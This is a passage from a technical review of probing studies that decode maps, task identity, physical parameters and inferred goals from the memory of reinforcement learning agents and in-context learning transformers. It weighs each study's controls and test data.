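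A study of this question would also need data with known friction and mass. Many vision-language-action models learn from recordings of real robots, where nobody has measured the friction of the table or the mass of each object. Researchers could weigh visually identical containers with different contents, have the robot lift each one, and probe the activations before and after the lift. If the mass could be decoded only after the lift, and still could be once the container was back on the table, the model would have learned it from the lift and retained it.

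## Decoding maps from the memory of navigation agents

The hidden parameter has many more parts for an agent navigating a building than for a robot hand, which has to estimate only a few physical quantities. The layout of a 10 × 10 maze can amount to 100 yes-or-no facts about where the walls are, and the agent learns them only by moving around. What we can conclude about an agent's memory from a decoded map depends heavily on whether the agent trained in the same building.

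### Map identity and map content

An agent trained in a single maze can store the layout in its weights, so its memory has to supply only its current position. Early decoding studies used agents of this kind. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) fitted a linear classifier to the LSTMs of agents that saw a 3D maze in first person. In one maze, the classifier's accuracy at locating the agent was 85.5% for an agent also trained to predict depth, and about 50% for both a plain LSTM agent and a memoryless one. In another maze, accuracy was higher for the plain LSTM agent (87.8%) than for a more elaborate one (68.5%). *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) decoded the direction of the goal from the LSTM of an agent navigating a city, with an average error of about 60°, compared with 90° for random guesses.

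Even when an agent trains on several maps, a decoder may draw them perfectly from a memory that contains no layouts. Suppose an agent trains in ten mazes and a decoder learns to draw the walls from the agent's memory in the same ten. Telling ten mazes apart takes only 3.3 bits, so the memory could hold only the maze's index, and the decoder could have memorized the layout that goes with each index. To rule this out, researchers have to test the agent and the decoder in layouts that neither trained on.

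In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) retrained a simplified version of one of the 2016 agents. They divided the time it took to find a goal for the first time by its average time on later visits. A ratio above 1 means that the agent benefits from what it has learned. In a single fixed maze where the goal moved between episodes, the average ratio was above 1, although the agent's routes were longer than necessary. After training on 1,000 mazes, the ratio was close to 1 even in mazes from the training set, and the researchers found no evidence of map use in 100 new ones. These agents apparently didn't use information about which maze they were in or how it was laid out.

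### Navigating with no sense but self-motion

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough study of map content. Its agents moved through simulated replicas of real houses towards a goal given as a position relative to the start, such as 5 m north and 2 m west. An agent could step forward 0.25 m, turn by 10° or stop. It sensed only its position and heading relative to where it began, and had no vision or touch. Because the coordinates were reset in each episode, they did not reveal which house the agent was in.

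The policy was a three-layer LSTM whose hidden and cell states together contain 3,072 numbers. The researchers trained it in 483 houses, rewarding it for getting closer to the goal, and tested it in 18 others. It reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, with a path efficiency of 62.9%. Path efficiency is the shortest path's length divided by the length of the agent's path, averaged over episodes, with failures counted as zero. A hand-written algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits had a path efficiency of 46%, even with an oracle telling it whether to turn left or right.

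Without memory, the agent almost never succeeded. Wijmans and colleagues also limited the LSTM to its most recent observations, and performance kept improving until this window reached about 1,000 steps, or 89 m of walking. Shortening the history could hurt performance simply because the network wasn't trained that way, but agents trained with memory limited to 256 steps or fewer also did worse than the unrestricted agent.

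The same network, trained instead in a single house with fixed coordinates, took almost the shortest path every time and stopped following walls. It never reached the goal in a new house, because its map was in its weights.

A blind agent can find a wall only by walking into it. It has no collision sensor, but it can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position changes by an unusual amount. A linear classifier on the memory could tell with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and the ten most heavily weighted units were enough for 96%. Wijmans and colleagues compare these accuracies with 50% for random guessing, but always guessing the more common outcome would score higher than that if collisions were rare. Detecting a collision requires only the previous position and action, so the classifier does not show that the agent stores where the walls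 are.

### Transplanting the memory

To test for longer-lasting knowledge of the house, Wijmans and colleagues moved one agent's memory into another:

1. The first agent walks from a start S to a target T in a house that neither agent trained in.
2. The researchers place a second agent at S, facing the direction in which the first agent ended up, and set its LSTM's hidden and cell states to the first agent's final values.
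3. The second agent walks from S to T, using the same sensors as the first.

The second agent has the same architecture as the first, but the researchers train it separately, by reinforcement learning, to navigate with inherited memories. They call it a probe, although it is a complete navigation agent. Its training does not change the first agent.

The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. This comparison exaggerates the value of the memory, because the researchers had to exclude the 5% of episodes in which the first agent never arrived. That exclusion alone would raise the first agent's score to about 66%. The controls give a fairer comparison. One second agent started with a memory of all zeros, and another inherited the memory of an untrained LSTM that the researchers had moved along the first agent's path. Both had a path efficiency of about 72%,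 13 points below the agent with the trained memory, and their success rates were 4 points lower. So roughly 13 points of the 22-point difference come from what the first agent stored.

The memory was equally useful for the journey back from T to S, which rules out a simple recording of the first agent's actions. The researchers also switched off the second agent's position sensor, leaving it only the inherited memory and its own last action. The agent could still often complete trips of up to 5 m.

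Much of the gain came from skipping detours. In 216 episodes that the researchers labelled by hand, 62% of the first agent's paths contained at least one loop, and the average loop was about 8 m long. By the researchers' measure, the second agent cut out more than twice as much of the detours with the trained memory as with either control. Wijmans and colleagues also report that the second agent went through places the first had never visited, and conclude that the memory contains inferences about unexplored space. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. On episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point on the first one's path, little more than a single step. An agent with an empty memory would stray from that path too, and the researchers don't report this distance for the controls.

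The memory might contain something simpler than a map, such as a route stored as a list of positions between S and T with the loops removed. The second agent always knows its own position, so it could follow such a list in either direction. Every journey in the experiment ran between the same two points, so the experiment can't distinguish a route from a map. A stronger test would send the second agent between two other places that the first agent had passed on separate parts of its trip. If the trained memory still gave an advantage over the controls, it would have to contain information about how those places connect.

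The same ambiguity affects a more recent study, *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Jin and Jia, 2025). A recurrent agent with a 3 × 3 view navigated 10 × 10 mazes. Each time it reached the goal, the researchers returned it to the start without resetting its memory, and its paths became shorter over successive attempts. In 10,000 new mazes, it reached the goal 96% of the time, and its last path was close to optimal. This is good evidence that the agent learns within an episode, whereas Dhiman and colleagues' agents showed no such improvement on new maps. But to repeat a trip from the same start, an agent only needs to remember a route. Jin and Jia's main analysis found strong correlations between the memory and images of the agent's paths, which is again evidence about routes more than walls.

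### Decoding a floor plan

Wijmans and colleagues looked for the map more directly by training a decoder network to reconstruct it from the agent's memory. The decoder takes the 3,072 numbers of the final memory state, passes them through two fully connected layers, and expands the result in stages into a 96 × 96 grid. For each cell, it predicts whether the agent could walk there. It only has to make predictions within 2.5 m of places the agent visited. They trained the decoder on memory states from the training houses and tested it on 5,000 episodes in new houses.

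They scored each map by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true maps share divided by the total area they cover together. The average was 32.5% for the trained agent's memory and 12.5% for an untrained network's. For two regions of the same size, these scores mean that about half and a little over a fifth of each region, respectively, lies inside the other. The decoded maps are therefore rough, but clearly better than the control.

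Some of the detail in the decoded maps comes from the decoder. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, which the agent had never touched and so could not have sensed. The decoder had trained on hundreds of houses, from which it could learn that a long straight walk beside a wall usually means a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the memory is necessary but not sufficient for these predictions.

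Comparing against an untrained network addresses only part of the problem. Its decoder could learn the same regularities about houses, so those regularities can't explain the 20-point gap by themselves. But an untrained LSTM loses old observations quickly, and its final state may hold little information about where the agent went. The trained memory might record the path well but not the walls, and the decoder could then draw the likely surroundings of that path. Feeding the decoder only the recorded positions, without an LSTM, would show how much of a floor plan can be predicted from the path.

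### Missing detours

The memory holds an incomplete record of the path. Wijmans and colleagues trained further decoders to predict where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. At 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for decoders that received the memory from a different trajectory. Errors were larger for positions on detours, and the researchers conclude that the agent keeps what matters for reaching its goal and forgets the rest. This would help explain the transplant result, because a second agent can't repeat a detour that is missing from its memory. But even if the memory were equally imprecise about the whole path, detours would be the hardest part to recover, because a decoder with imprecise information would tend to predict a smooth route that leaves them out.

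The choice of test data matters as much for probes of past positions as it does for probes of friction. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) uses linear decoders to predict an agent's past and future positions from a 512-unit recurrent memory, training them on the first 75% of each episode and testing them on the rest. A decoder that passes this test may still fail in a new arena, because its training and test data come from the same one. Wijmans and colleagues tested their decoder in houses that were new to both it and the agent.

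### Agents that can see

Wijmans and colleagues got mixed results when they applied their map decoder to an agent with a depth camera as well as the position sensor, although one would expect the camera to help the agent build a better map. The overlap with the true map was 40.1% for the trained memory and 42.9% for the untrained one. On a second measure, which averages the accuracy on walkable and blocked cells so that guessing scores 50%, the trained memory scored 61.8% and the untrained one 53.1%. The second measure is probably more informative, since a decoder that labels nearly every cell as walkable can get a high overlap if most of the area near the path is open. But a score of 61.8% still indicates a poor map.

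Sighted agents may not need a map, since they solve this task almost perfectly and a policy that can see the next obstacle has little reason to remember the last one. Wijmans and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution. They also suggest that the memory may hold something sparser, such as a graph of connected places, which a decoder for detailed grids could miss. Alternatively, the network may struggle to combine views from different positions into one layout. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of standard recurrent units and modifies them to correct it.

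Other studies have examined what sighted agents store about their surroundings. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) moved trained and untrained agents along the same human-chosen paths, so that all had the same experience. From the memory of an agent trained to find objects, they could predict whether a nearby spot straight ahead was reachable, with an AUROC of 0.75. Predictions were worse for spots behind the agent, which is consistent with a memory that mostly reflects the current view. For agents that navigated to a given point, such predictions were also possible from untrained networks. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) analysed how a real robot's memory holds the structure of a scene.

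A fairer test would use a task that an agent can't solve by sight alone. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) designed a task that requires an agent to return repeatedly to coloured objects that are usually out of view. When they decode walls from a model's memory, they score only the second half of each 1,000-step recording, because before then the memory can't contain the parts of the maze that are still unexplored. They also give the probe the agent's true position, since the model has no access to the coordinates in which the walls are defined. A linear probe could not recover the layout, so they used a network with four hidden layers and checked separately that it was not working out the layout by itself.

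They also trained Dreamer's memory to predict where the objects were. In the smallest mazes this hardly changed the average number of objects the agent reached (33.2 to 33.9), but in the next two sizes it rose from 31.4 to 44.5 and from 21.4 to 37.3. Without this extra training, the agent's memory in the larger mazes apparently either lacked useful information about object locations or held it in a form that the policy couldn't use.

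Some designers now train an agent's memory to hold a map. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) organizes a legged robot's memory by location and trains an extra output to reconstruct the maze from it while the robot learns to walk. Decoding the maze from that memory would show only that the training worked, as with friction in rapid motor adaptation.

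## Decoding task identity from in-context reinforcement learning transformers

An LSTM has to compress a long walk through a house into a fixed set of numbers. A transformer keeps a token for every step that fits in its context, so all the evidence those steps give about its current task remains available. A probe can reveal whether the network has combined that evidence into something useful. The probe's target is usually the task identity, meaning which task from the training family the policy is facing. In a navigation family, for example, this might be the cell containing the reward.

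### Two ways to train a transformer to adapt

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate the process of learning. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saved its learning history, from the first episodes to the final policy. The transformer learned to predict each action in these histories from the observations, actions and rewards before it, including those from earlier episodes. When it acts in a new task, its context fills with its own steps, and its behaviour improves from one episode to the next.

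One of Laskin and colleagues' tasks, Dark Room, is a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent observes only its own coordinates, so tasks with different goals look identical until a reward arrives. To predict what the learning algorithm will do next, the transformer must infer from the context where the goal is and how far the learning has progressed. A short context shows no progress, and they found that the transformer needed a context of two to four episodes to become near-optimal. A version trained only on expert trajectories failed to learn in context in most of their tasks.

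Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained on correct answers instead of learning histories. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives a set D of past transitions from one task, together with a query state s, and learns to predict the optimal action a*. The researchers know each training task and can compute this label, but the transformer never receives the task itself. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is

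p(a* | s, D) = Σ p(τ | D) · π_τ(a* | s),

where the sum runs over all tasks τ, p(τ | D) is the belief about the task given the transitions, and π_τ is the optimal policy for task τ. Training therefore rewards the network for inferring the task from D. If the network fits its training distribution exactly, sampling actions from this prediction is equivalent to posterior sampling (drawing a task from the belief and acting optimally for it), although Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, found that trained versions violate conditions that any posterior sampler must meet.

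The formula does not require the network to identify the task completely. If every goal still possible lies to the agent's right, moving right is optimal for all of them, and the network can predict that action without distinguishing the goals. A probe for the exact goal may then fail even though the policy has inferred everything it needs for that decision.

The actions in the context can also reveal the task to a probe. Late in a learning history, the source algorithm walks straight to the goal, because its weights retain what it learned in episodes no longer in the context. A probe could then find the goal from the agent's path, even if the network ignored the rewards. Expert demonstrations cause the same problem. It is safer to record memory states on contexts from random exploration or from the transformer's own behaviour, where the actions depend on the task only through what the agent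 has observed.

### Choosing the layer and the token

An LSTM has one memory state to probe at each step, whereas a three-layer transformer with 200 transitions in its context has 600 sets of activations. The order of the tokens determines which of these could contain the task, because a token in these transformers can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Activations for a token recorded before the agent first found the reward therefore can't contain the goal's location, so a probe's failure there isn't evidence of a flaw in the network.

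The position of the query state matters too. Lee and colleagues put it before the transitions, so the representation of every context token can depend on it. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, put it last and stopped the context tokens from attending to it. Whatever a probe decodes from their context tokens was therefore computed from experience alone, without information about the state in which the network had to act.

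The network computes the action from the query token, which at each layer reads the context tokens as they enter that layer. The final layer's updates to the context tokens therefore never affect the output. To learn what information the network could have used, a researcher should probe the context tokens at each layer's input and the query token at each layer's output.

Evidence can also stay spread over many tokens. Lee and colleagues trained one model on bandits, which are tasks with a single state and several actions, or arms, that give random rewards. Their bandits had five arms, and the context held up to 500 pulls. The evidence about which arm is best therefore starts out in up to 500 separate tokens, and no single position contains the total until attention adds it up. Averaging the activations over all tokens to get around this does part of the adding for the network. If each token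 records one pull, the average already contains the share of pulls that went to each arm.

The best layer to probe varies between networks. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports probes on a six-layer transformer trained on recorded behaviour in a gridworld. The hidden subgoals behind the behaviour became linearly decodable only deep in the network, and the probes did worse once the transformer had trained for more than 100,000 steps. A result from one layer at one point in training may therefore not hold for the same network later in training. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) fits a separate linear probe for every layer, component and input position. Choosing the best of so many probes requires validation data.

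### Position and direction in a gridworld

Fang and Rajan carried out the most detailed analysis of this kind on a Decision-Pretrained Transformer with three layers and 512 activations per token. One family of tasks was 5 × 5 gridworlds, each with a reward in one cell. The network received each cell as a sensory code of ten random numbers instead of coordinates. The codes were redrawn for every task, and nearby cells had similar codes. The context held up to 200 steps of a random walk, and each token combined a state, an action, the next state and the reward.

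In gridworlds with new codes and new reward cells, the transformer nearly reached its best performance after a single reward in the context. It beat Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained to convergence on the same transitions. When the context showed only a roundabout route to the reward, the transformer took the shortest path in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a random policy, and often went through cells that the context had never shown.

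The researchers then fitted linear probes to the query token. By the second layer, the probes could predict the agent's row and column with a combined error of less than one cell, compared with an average of 2.4 cells for always guessing the centre. The same cell has an unrelated sensory code in each task, so the network must have used the transitions in the context to work out where each code belongs on the grid.

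The direction from the agent to the goal was also decodable by the second layer. Because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers, Fang and Rajan fitted one probe to the sine of the angle and another to the cosine, then converted the two predictions back into an angle.

Their tests of value show that a probe can find a quantity the network may not represent. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the discounted reward that the best policy would earn from there. When the only reward is d moves away, they define the value as γ^d, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Linear probes predicted value well, with an error of only 0.04 in the final layer for γ = 0.8. This could suggest that the transformer learns values in its context, as Q-learning does.

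Fang and Rajan suspected that the probe was decoding position instead, so they trained another to predict a false value, calculated from the straight-line distance to the goal instead of the number of moves. If the goal is two cells up and two cells to the right, it is four moves away but only 2.8 cells in a straight line, so with γ = 0.8 the true value is 0.41 and the false one 0.53. The agent can't move diagonally, so Q-learning would learn the true value. But the probes predicted the false value more accurately, and Fang and Rajan concluded that the network represents the layout of the grid and not the value of each state.

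The comparison is not decisive, because the researchers compared absolute errors. Over random pairs of cells, the false value has a standard deviation of about 0.16 and the true one about 0.19, so the false value would have a smaller error even if the probes captured both equally well. Comparing R² would correct for this. The experiment still shows that accurate value predictions are weak evidence of stored values when a probe can also read position, since position and goal together nearly determine the value.

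To find which tokens the decision depends on, the researchers blocked the query token's attention to all context tokens that involved a chosen state, one layer at a time, and measured how much worse the network became at predicting the correct action. Masking in the first or third layer made little difference. In the second layer, performance fell when the masked tokens involved states near the agent or the goal, but not when they involved states in between, which is further evidence against the idea that the network plans a path. The direction to the goal also becomes decodable in the second layer, so the masking and probing results agree.

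On this account, the network uses neighbouring transitions to arrange the cells on a grid, works out the direction from the agent to the goal, and picks an action that leads that way. This would explain the shortcuts, since heading toward the goal can take the agent through cells it has never visited.

### Cached results in tree mazes

Fang and Rajan's other family of tasks used binary trees, in which a direction is of no use. The trees had up to seven levels and a reward at the end of one branch. The agent could stay, return to the parent node or move to either child. Fang and Rajan trained it on irregular trees and held out the full tree of 127 nodes for testing.

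Value was even harder to decode here. With γ = 0.8, the best R² was 0.53. With γ = 0.4 the probes did well, but the value at this discount drops to 0.06 three steps from the reward, so it could guide the agent only at the very end.

The task has a simple structure that the network could exploit. The best action is to move to a child at six nodes on the path from the root to the reward, and to go back to the parent everywhere else except at the reward itself. The network therefore only has to detect whether the agent is on this path and, if so, which child to move to.

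Its context tokens contained the information this strategy requires. Probes could predict from a token whether its transition lay on the path to the reward and which action would reverse the transition. The path label became decodable in earlier layers for transitions close to the reward or far from it than for those in the middle, where the network has to combine more steps to determine the label. The tokens don't contain this information when they enter the network, because a transition near the root looks much the same whether or not the reward lies beyond it.

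Fang and Rajan then tested which tokens are enough. In the last layer, they let the query token attend only to transitions that involved the agent's current state, and the output did not change. It also stayed the same when they kept only those on the path, in either direction, but got worse when they kept only transitions off the path. They conclude that the network caches intermediate results in its context tokens and looks them up when it acts.

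This means probing only the query token can underestimate how much a transformer has computed. It also makes stored experience harder to distinguish from computed belief, since the same token contains both. Fang and Rajan analysed only the best of several trained networks for each family, so other training runs may have produced different solutions. A six-layer version for the tree mazes developed a similar branching structure in its middle layers rather than its first, which looked disorganized.

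### When counts are enough

A probe that recovers the task may be doing the inference itself. Suppose a bandit has two levers. In task A, the left lever pays out 75% of the time and the right one 25%. In task B, these rates are the other way round. Each win on the left makes A three times as likely relative to B, and each loss makes it a third as likely. The right lever has the opposite effect. If the tasks are equally likely at the start,

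log-odds of A = ln 3 × [(left wins − left losses) − (right wins − right losses)].

After three wins and one loss on the left, and two losses on the right, the bracket equals 4, so the odds are 81 to 1 and the belief in A is 98.8%.

Suppose a network's memory contains only the four counts and the network has never compared the two tasks. A logistic regression trained to predict the task would learn weights of ln 3 and −ln 3 and output the exact belief. No probe could be more accurate, but the knowledge of how A and B differ would be in the probe. The same happens with any finite set of win-or-lose bandits, because the log of the posterior is a weighted sum of the counts, up to a constant that is the same for every task. Restricting the probe to a linear model usually guards against this, but it doesn't help here.

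Four wins on the left and no other pulls would also make the bracket equal 4, so a memory that stored only the belief would be the same in both cases, while one that stored the counts would differ. A researcher can collect contexts that lead to the same belief and train a probe to predict the number of pulls on each lever from the memory. If the probe succeeds, the memory contains more than the belief. If a well-trained probe fails, the network has probably reduced its experience to the belief or something close to it. This test has to use a token where the network has already combined the evidence, because the full set of context tokens always contains the counts.

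The difference matters most in a new task. If both levers pay out 90% of the time, the counts soon show that something is unusual. But as long as the agent pulls both levers equally often, the log-odds of A and B stay near zero, as they would with no evidence.

### Task vectors in Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tested this distinction directly, but in sequence prediction rather than reinforcement learning. The network takes no actions, receives no rewards and has no control over the evidence it receives. They drew a fixed number K of Markov chains at random, each a table of probabilities for moving between ten states, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from these chains. The task identity is the chain that produced the sequence.

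When K is small, the network memorizes the chains and uses the context to recognize the current one. Gibson and colleagues removed connections one at a time to trace how it does this. The first layer converts each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The researchers call the average a task vector. The last part of the network combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next state.

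To test whether the network relies on this vector, they ran it on a sequence from chain A and another from chain B, then replaced the first run's task vector with the second's. The network then predicted what would follow the current state of sequence A according to chain B's probabilities. The edit worked because one vector carried the task. Editing a single position can fail when other tokens contain the same information.

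This patching test shows that the later layers use the task vector, but not what the vector contains. It could represent the posterior over the K chains, or the frequencies of pairs of states, from which the later layers identify the chain. Either would produce the same patching result. Gibson and colleagues therefore compared two linear decoders on the task vector, one for the identity of the chain and one for the pair frequencies.

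Comparing the two scores directly would mean little, because the targets differ in difficulty, and a vector built for one target also contains information about the other. They dealt with this by training two reference vectors of the same size, one optimized for identifying the chain and one for representing the frequencies. For each target they calculated

score = (L_model − L_own) / (L_other − L_own),

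where L_model is the decoder's loss on the transformer's task vector, L_own is the loss on the reference vector built for that target, and L_other is the loss on the reference vector built for the other target. A score of 0 means that the transformer's vector is as good as one designed for the purpose. A score of 1 means that it is only as good as a by-product of the other purpose.

The score for pair frequencies was above 1 at every network width and number of chains they tried. The score for chain identity was below 1 when the number of chains was small enough for the width. They conclude that the task vector represents the posterior, but this conclusion doesn't extend to larger numbers of chains, where neither score was below 1.

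The distinction between posterior and frequencies is narrower than it sounds. As in the bandit, the average log-probability of a sequence's transitions under a given chain is a weighted sum of the sequence's pair frequencies. Averaging pair vectors can produce such sums, so the task vector summarizes the frequencies under either interpretation. The experiment shows that the network keeps the combinations of frequencies that distinguish the training chains and discards others. An average doesn't record how many transitions went into it, so this vector alone can't express how certain the network should be.

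The chain-identity decoder used sequences from the training chains, whereas the frequency decoder used sequences from new chains, where a network that has memorized its training chains predicts poorly. Testing the frequency decoder on new sequences from the training chains as well would show how much of its poor score comes from unfamiliar chains.

### Memorized tasks and new tasks

The solution a network learns depends on the number of training tasks. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them. Networks trained on more chains first learned a method that also worked on new ones, which was to look up earlier occurrences of the current state and predict what had tended to follow. With up to about 7,000 chains, however, they switched to memorizing if training continued for long enough. Two probing studies of the same architecture could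 therefore reach opposite conclusions because one trained its network for longer.

The general method would also give different probing results. At the last position, the network needs only how often each state followed the current one, which is one row of the chain's table. The evidence about the other nine rows stays spread over the context. A probe for the chain's identity at that position would probably do badly, even though the network predicts well on chains it has never seen.

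Memorizing the training tasks also makes inference faster. The network needs only six bits of information to pick one of 64 known chains, whereas it must estimate 90 independent probabilities to learn an unknown one. If a probe identifies the task from less evidence than an ideal learner without a list of the training tasks would need, the network has probably memorized them. Researchers can check this by comparing the probe's accuracy with that of two ideal learners, one that knows the training tasks and one that knows only the distribution they came from.

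A single network can infer its task in two ways. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from biased dice, regression problems and Markov chains. On training tasks, the activations were close to a weighted average of one vector per task, with weights that approximated the posterior. On new tasks, the network could often use statistics of the context, such as how often each face of the die had come up, which it represented in directions almost perpendicular to the task vectors. This happened only if training had included enough different tasks. A probe fitted on training tasks would learn the directions of the task vectors, so it could fail on a new task even if the network represented that task correctly in other directions.

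As with decoded maps, the transformer and the probe therefore both need to be tested on tasks absent from their own training. Since a new task has no index among the training tasks, the probe should instead predict a parameter that every task has, such as the goal's coordinates or each lever's payout rate.

Published studies meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Study | Target of the probe | Test data for the probe | Tasks new to the transformer? |
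|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and Rajan, gridworld | Position, direction to goal | 60 tasks not used to fit the probe | No |
| Fang and Rajan, tree mazes | Path to reward, reverse action | 60 tasks not used to fit the probe | Yes |
| Gibson and colleagues | Identity of the chain | Sequences from the training chains | No |
| Gibson and colleagues | Pair frequencies | Sequences from new chains | Yes |
| *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* | Which of two rules produced a sequence | 1,000 sequences per rule | No |

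In the last study, the 1,000 test sequences for each rule are new to the probe, but the transformer may have trained on them. Some may come from the same longer trajectory as a sequence used to fit the probe. A high score on this test shows that the activations distinguish two familiar rules.

Fang and Rajan took their gridworld probing tasks from the transformer's training set because those tasks covered 21 reward cells, while the validation and test sets covered only two each, too few for a probe of goal direction. Memorization is unlikely to explain their results, since the transformer also succeeded on new gridworlds. They could have removed the remaining doubt by drawing new sensory codes for the 21 familiar reward cells, which would have made each environment new while keeping the range of goals.

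Some test tasks are new only as combinations of familiar parts. In another of Laskin and colleagues' environments, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9 × 9 room, which gives 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer trained on fewer than 2,000 of them and was near-optimal on mostly unseen ones, but it had probably met almost every key position and every door position separately in training. Lee and colleagues held out whole goals, training on 80 goal cells in a 10 × 10 version of Dark Room and testing on the other 20. Given random exploration data with an average total reward of 1.1, the transformer earned 61.5. A network that had memorized the 80 training goals as the only possibilities would have given the other 20 no probability, so contexts from those 20 tasks would be good for probing for the goal's coordinates.

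## Decoding inferred goals and rewards

When a policy has to work out what earns reward, the goal is an environment parameter and the belief update in the first section still applies, but the evidence is different. Friction affects almost every movement of an object, so a policy learns about it by handling objects. If only the goal varies, the transition probabilities are the same for every candidate goal and cancel out of the update, leaving only the rewards as evidence. In many tasks, rewards are rare. If the goal belongs to another agent, the evidence is how that agent behaves.

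The goal also affects the policy's own movement much more directly than friction does. An agent that believes the reward is behind the left-hand door walks there. Its position, velocity and next action then predict the goal, so a probe may decode where the agent is heading instead of what it believes is rewarded. The direction to the goal, which Fang and Rajan decoded from a transformer, has this problem because it is nearly the same as the agent's best next move.

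### Given, inferred and fixed goals

A given goal, such as a written instruction or a marked square on a map, is part of the observation. Decoding it shows very little, because the probe may only be reading the input. An inferred goal is missing from the observation, so the policy has to work it out during the episode, and the policy's memory is the natural place to look for it. A fixed goal was the same throughout training, so the policy never had to represent an alternative. The goal may exist only as a tendency in the weights, with no activation that varies with it.

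*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how DeepMind trained agents on a huge range of games in XLand, a simulated 3D world. Each agent's input includes its goal, which lists one or more options, such as putting a black pyramid near a yellow sphere. The input doesn't include the reward, so the agent has to judge from what it sees whether it has achieved the goal.

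The researchers recorded activations from three parts of the network, including its LSTM, over 30,000 episodes. They clustered the activations without using any labels and tested whether the clusters predicted properties of the game. They counted a property as present if the balanced accuracy was at least 80%, where guessing would score 50%. Whether the agent was in a rewarding state met this threshold. The state of every condition in the goal, including those in options the agent might not be pursuing, did not meet it in any of the three parts.

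The paper gives weak evidence for its conclusion that the agent attends mainly to the option it is following. Clusters found without labels reflect whatever varies most in the activations and can miss a quantity that a trained probe would find. The positive result also needs a control for movement. In one of the paper's examples, the agent stops rearranging cubes once they are in the right places, so some clusters may reflect that the agent has stopped moving. Comparing these states with states where it stands still without having achieved its goal would test this.

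In a separate experiment on 500 simple tasks, the researchers replaced the goal partway through an episode. The agent then scored almost exactly as well as one whose memory they had reset at that moment, so any memory of the old goal did no lasting harm. An agent that had to infer its goal could not switch so quickly, because it would first need evidence that the reward had moved.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends goal probes to language models. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate gridworlds presented as text. They showed it the whole grid, partly to remove the need for memory and belief updating. Their probes recovered a coarse, nonlinearly encoded map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. Activations from before the model's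 written reasoning contained more about the layout and longer plans, while those from after it contained more about the next action. A probe can therefore recover more about the goal or more about the heading, depending on which token the researcher records.

### Rewards learned within an episode

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained LSTMs on families of related choice tasks and compared their activity with recordings from animal brains. Meta-reinforcement learning is another name for training an adaptive policy across many tasks. In one task, a 48-unit LSTM repeatedly chose between two options with different chances of reward. Its units encoded the last action, the last reward and the current value of the options.

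Units throughout the network also encoded the upcoming action, generally more strongly than the other variables. This makes the result for value ambiguous, because the network tends to choose the higher-value option, so a unit that encodes only the next choice will also correlate with value. Wang and colleagues used partial correlations to separate the last action, the last reward, their interaction and the value from one another, but apparently not from the upcoming action.

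They did include the next action in a later analysis of volatility, which is how often the reward probabilities change. The probabilities were stable for half of each test episode and switched every 25 trials in the other half. A good learner should give more weight to recent outcomes in the volatile half. About 37% of the units tracked volatility, and accounting for the next action, the previous reward and the current reward probability made little difference. On held-out episodes, a regression on the LSTM's activations also reproduced a Bayesian model's volatility estimates. This fits behavioural evidence from *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), in which an LSTM adjusted its learning rate to the episode's volatility.

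In a task with a hidden goal location, not receiving a reward is also evidence. In a 5 × 5 gridworld, Zintgraf and colleagues read the agent's belief from the part of their model that predicts the reward in each cell. Before the agent moved, the predicted chance of reward was spread over the cells where the goal could be. This chance fell to zero in each cell the agent visited without finding the goal. When the agent found the goal, the variance of the model's five-number task representation dropped close to zero. The encoder was trained to predict rewards, so a policy trained only to maximize reward would need a separate test, using a probe with one output per cell.

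Accuracy is a poor score for such a probe. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in any of 24 cells and the agent has searched 11. It has found the goal in 11/24 of episodes, and in the rest the best possible guess is right one time in 13. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

11/24 + (13/24 × 1/13) = 50%.

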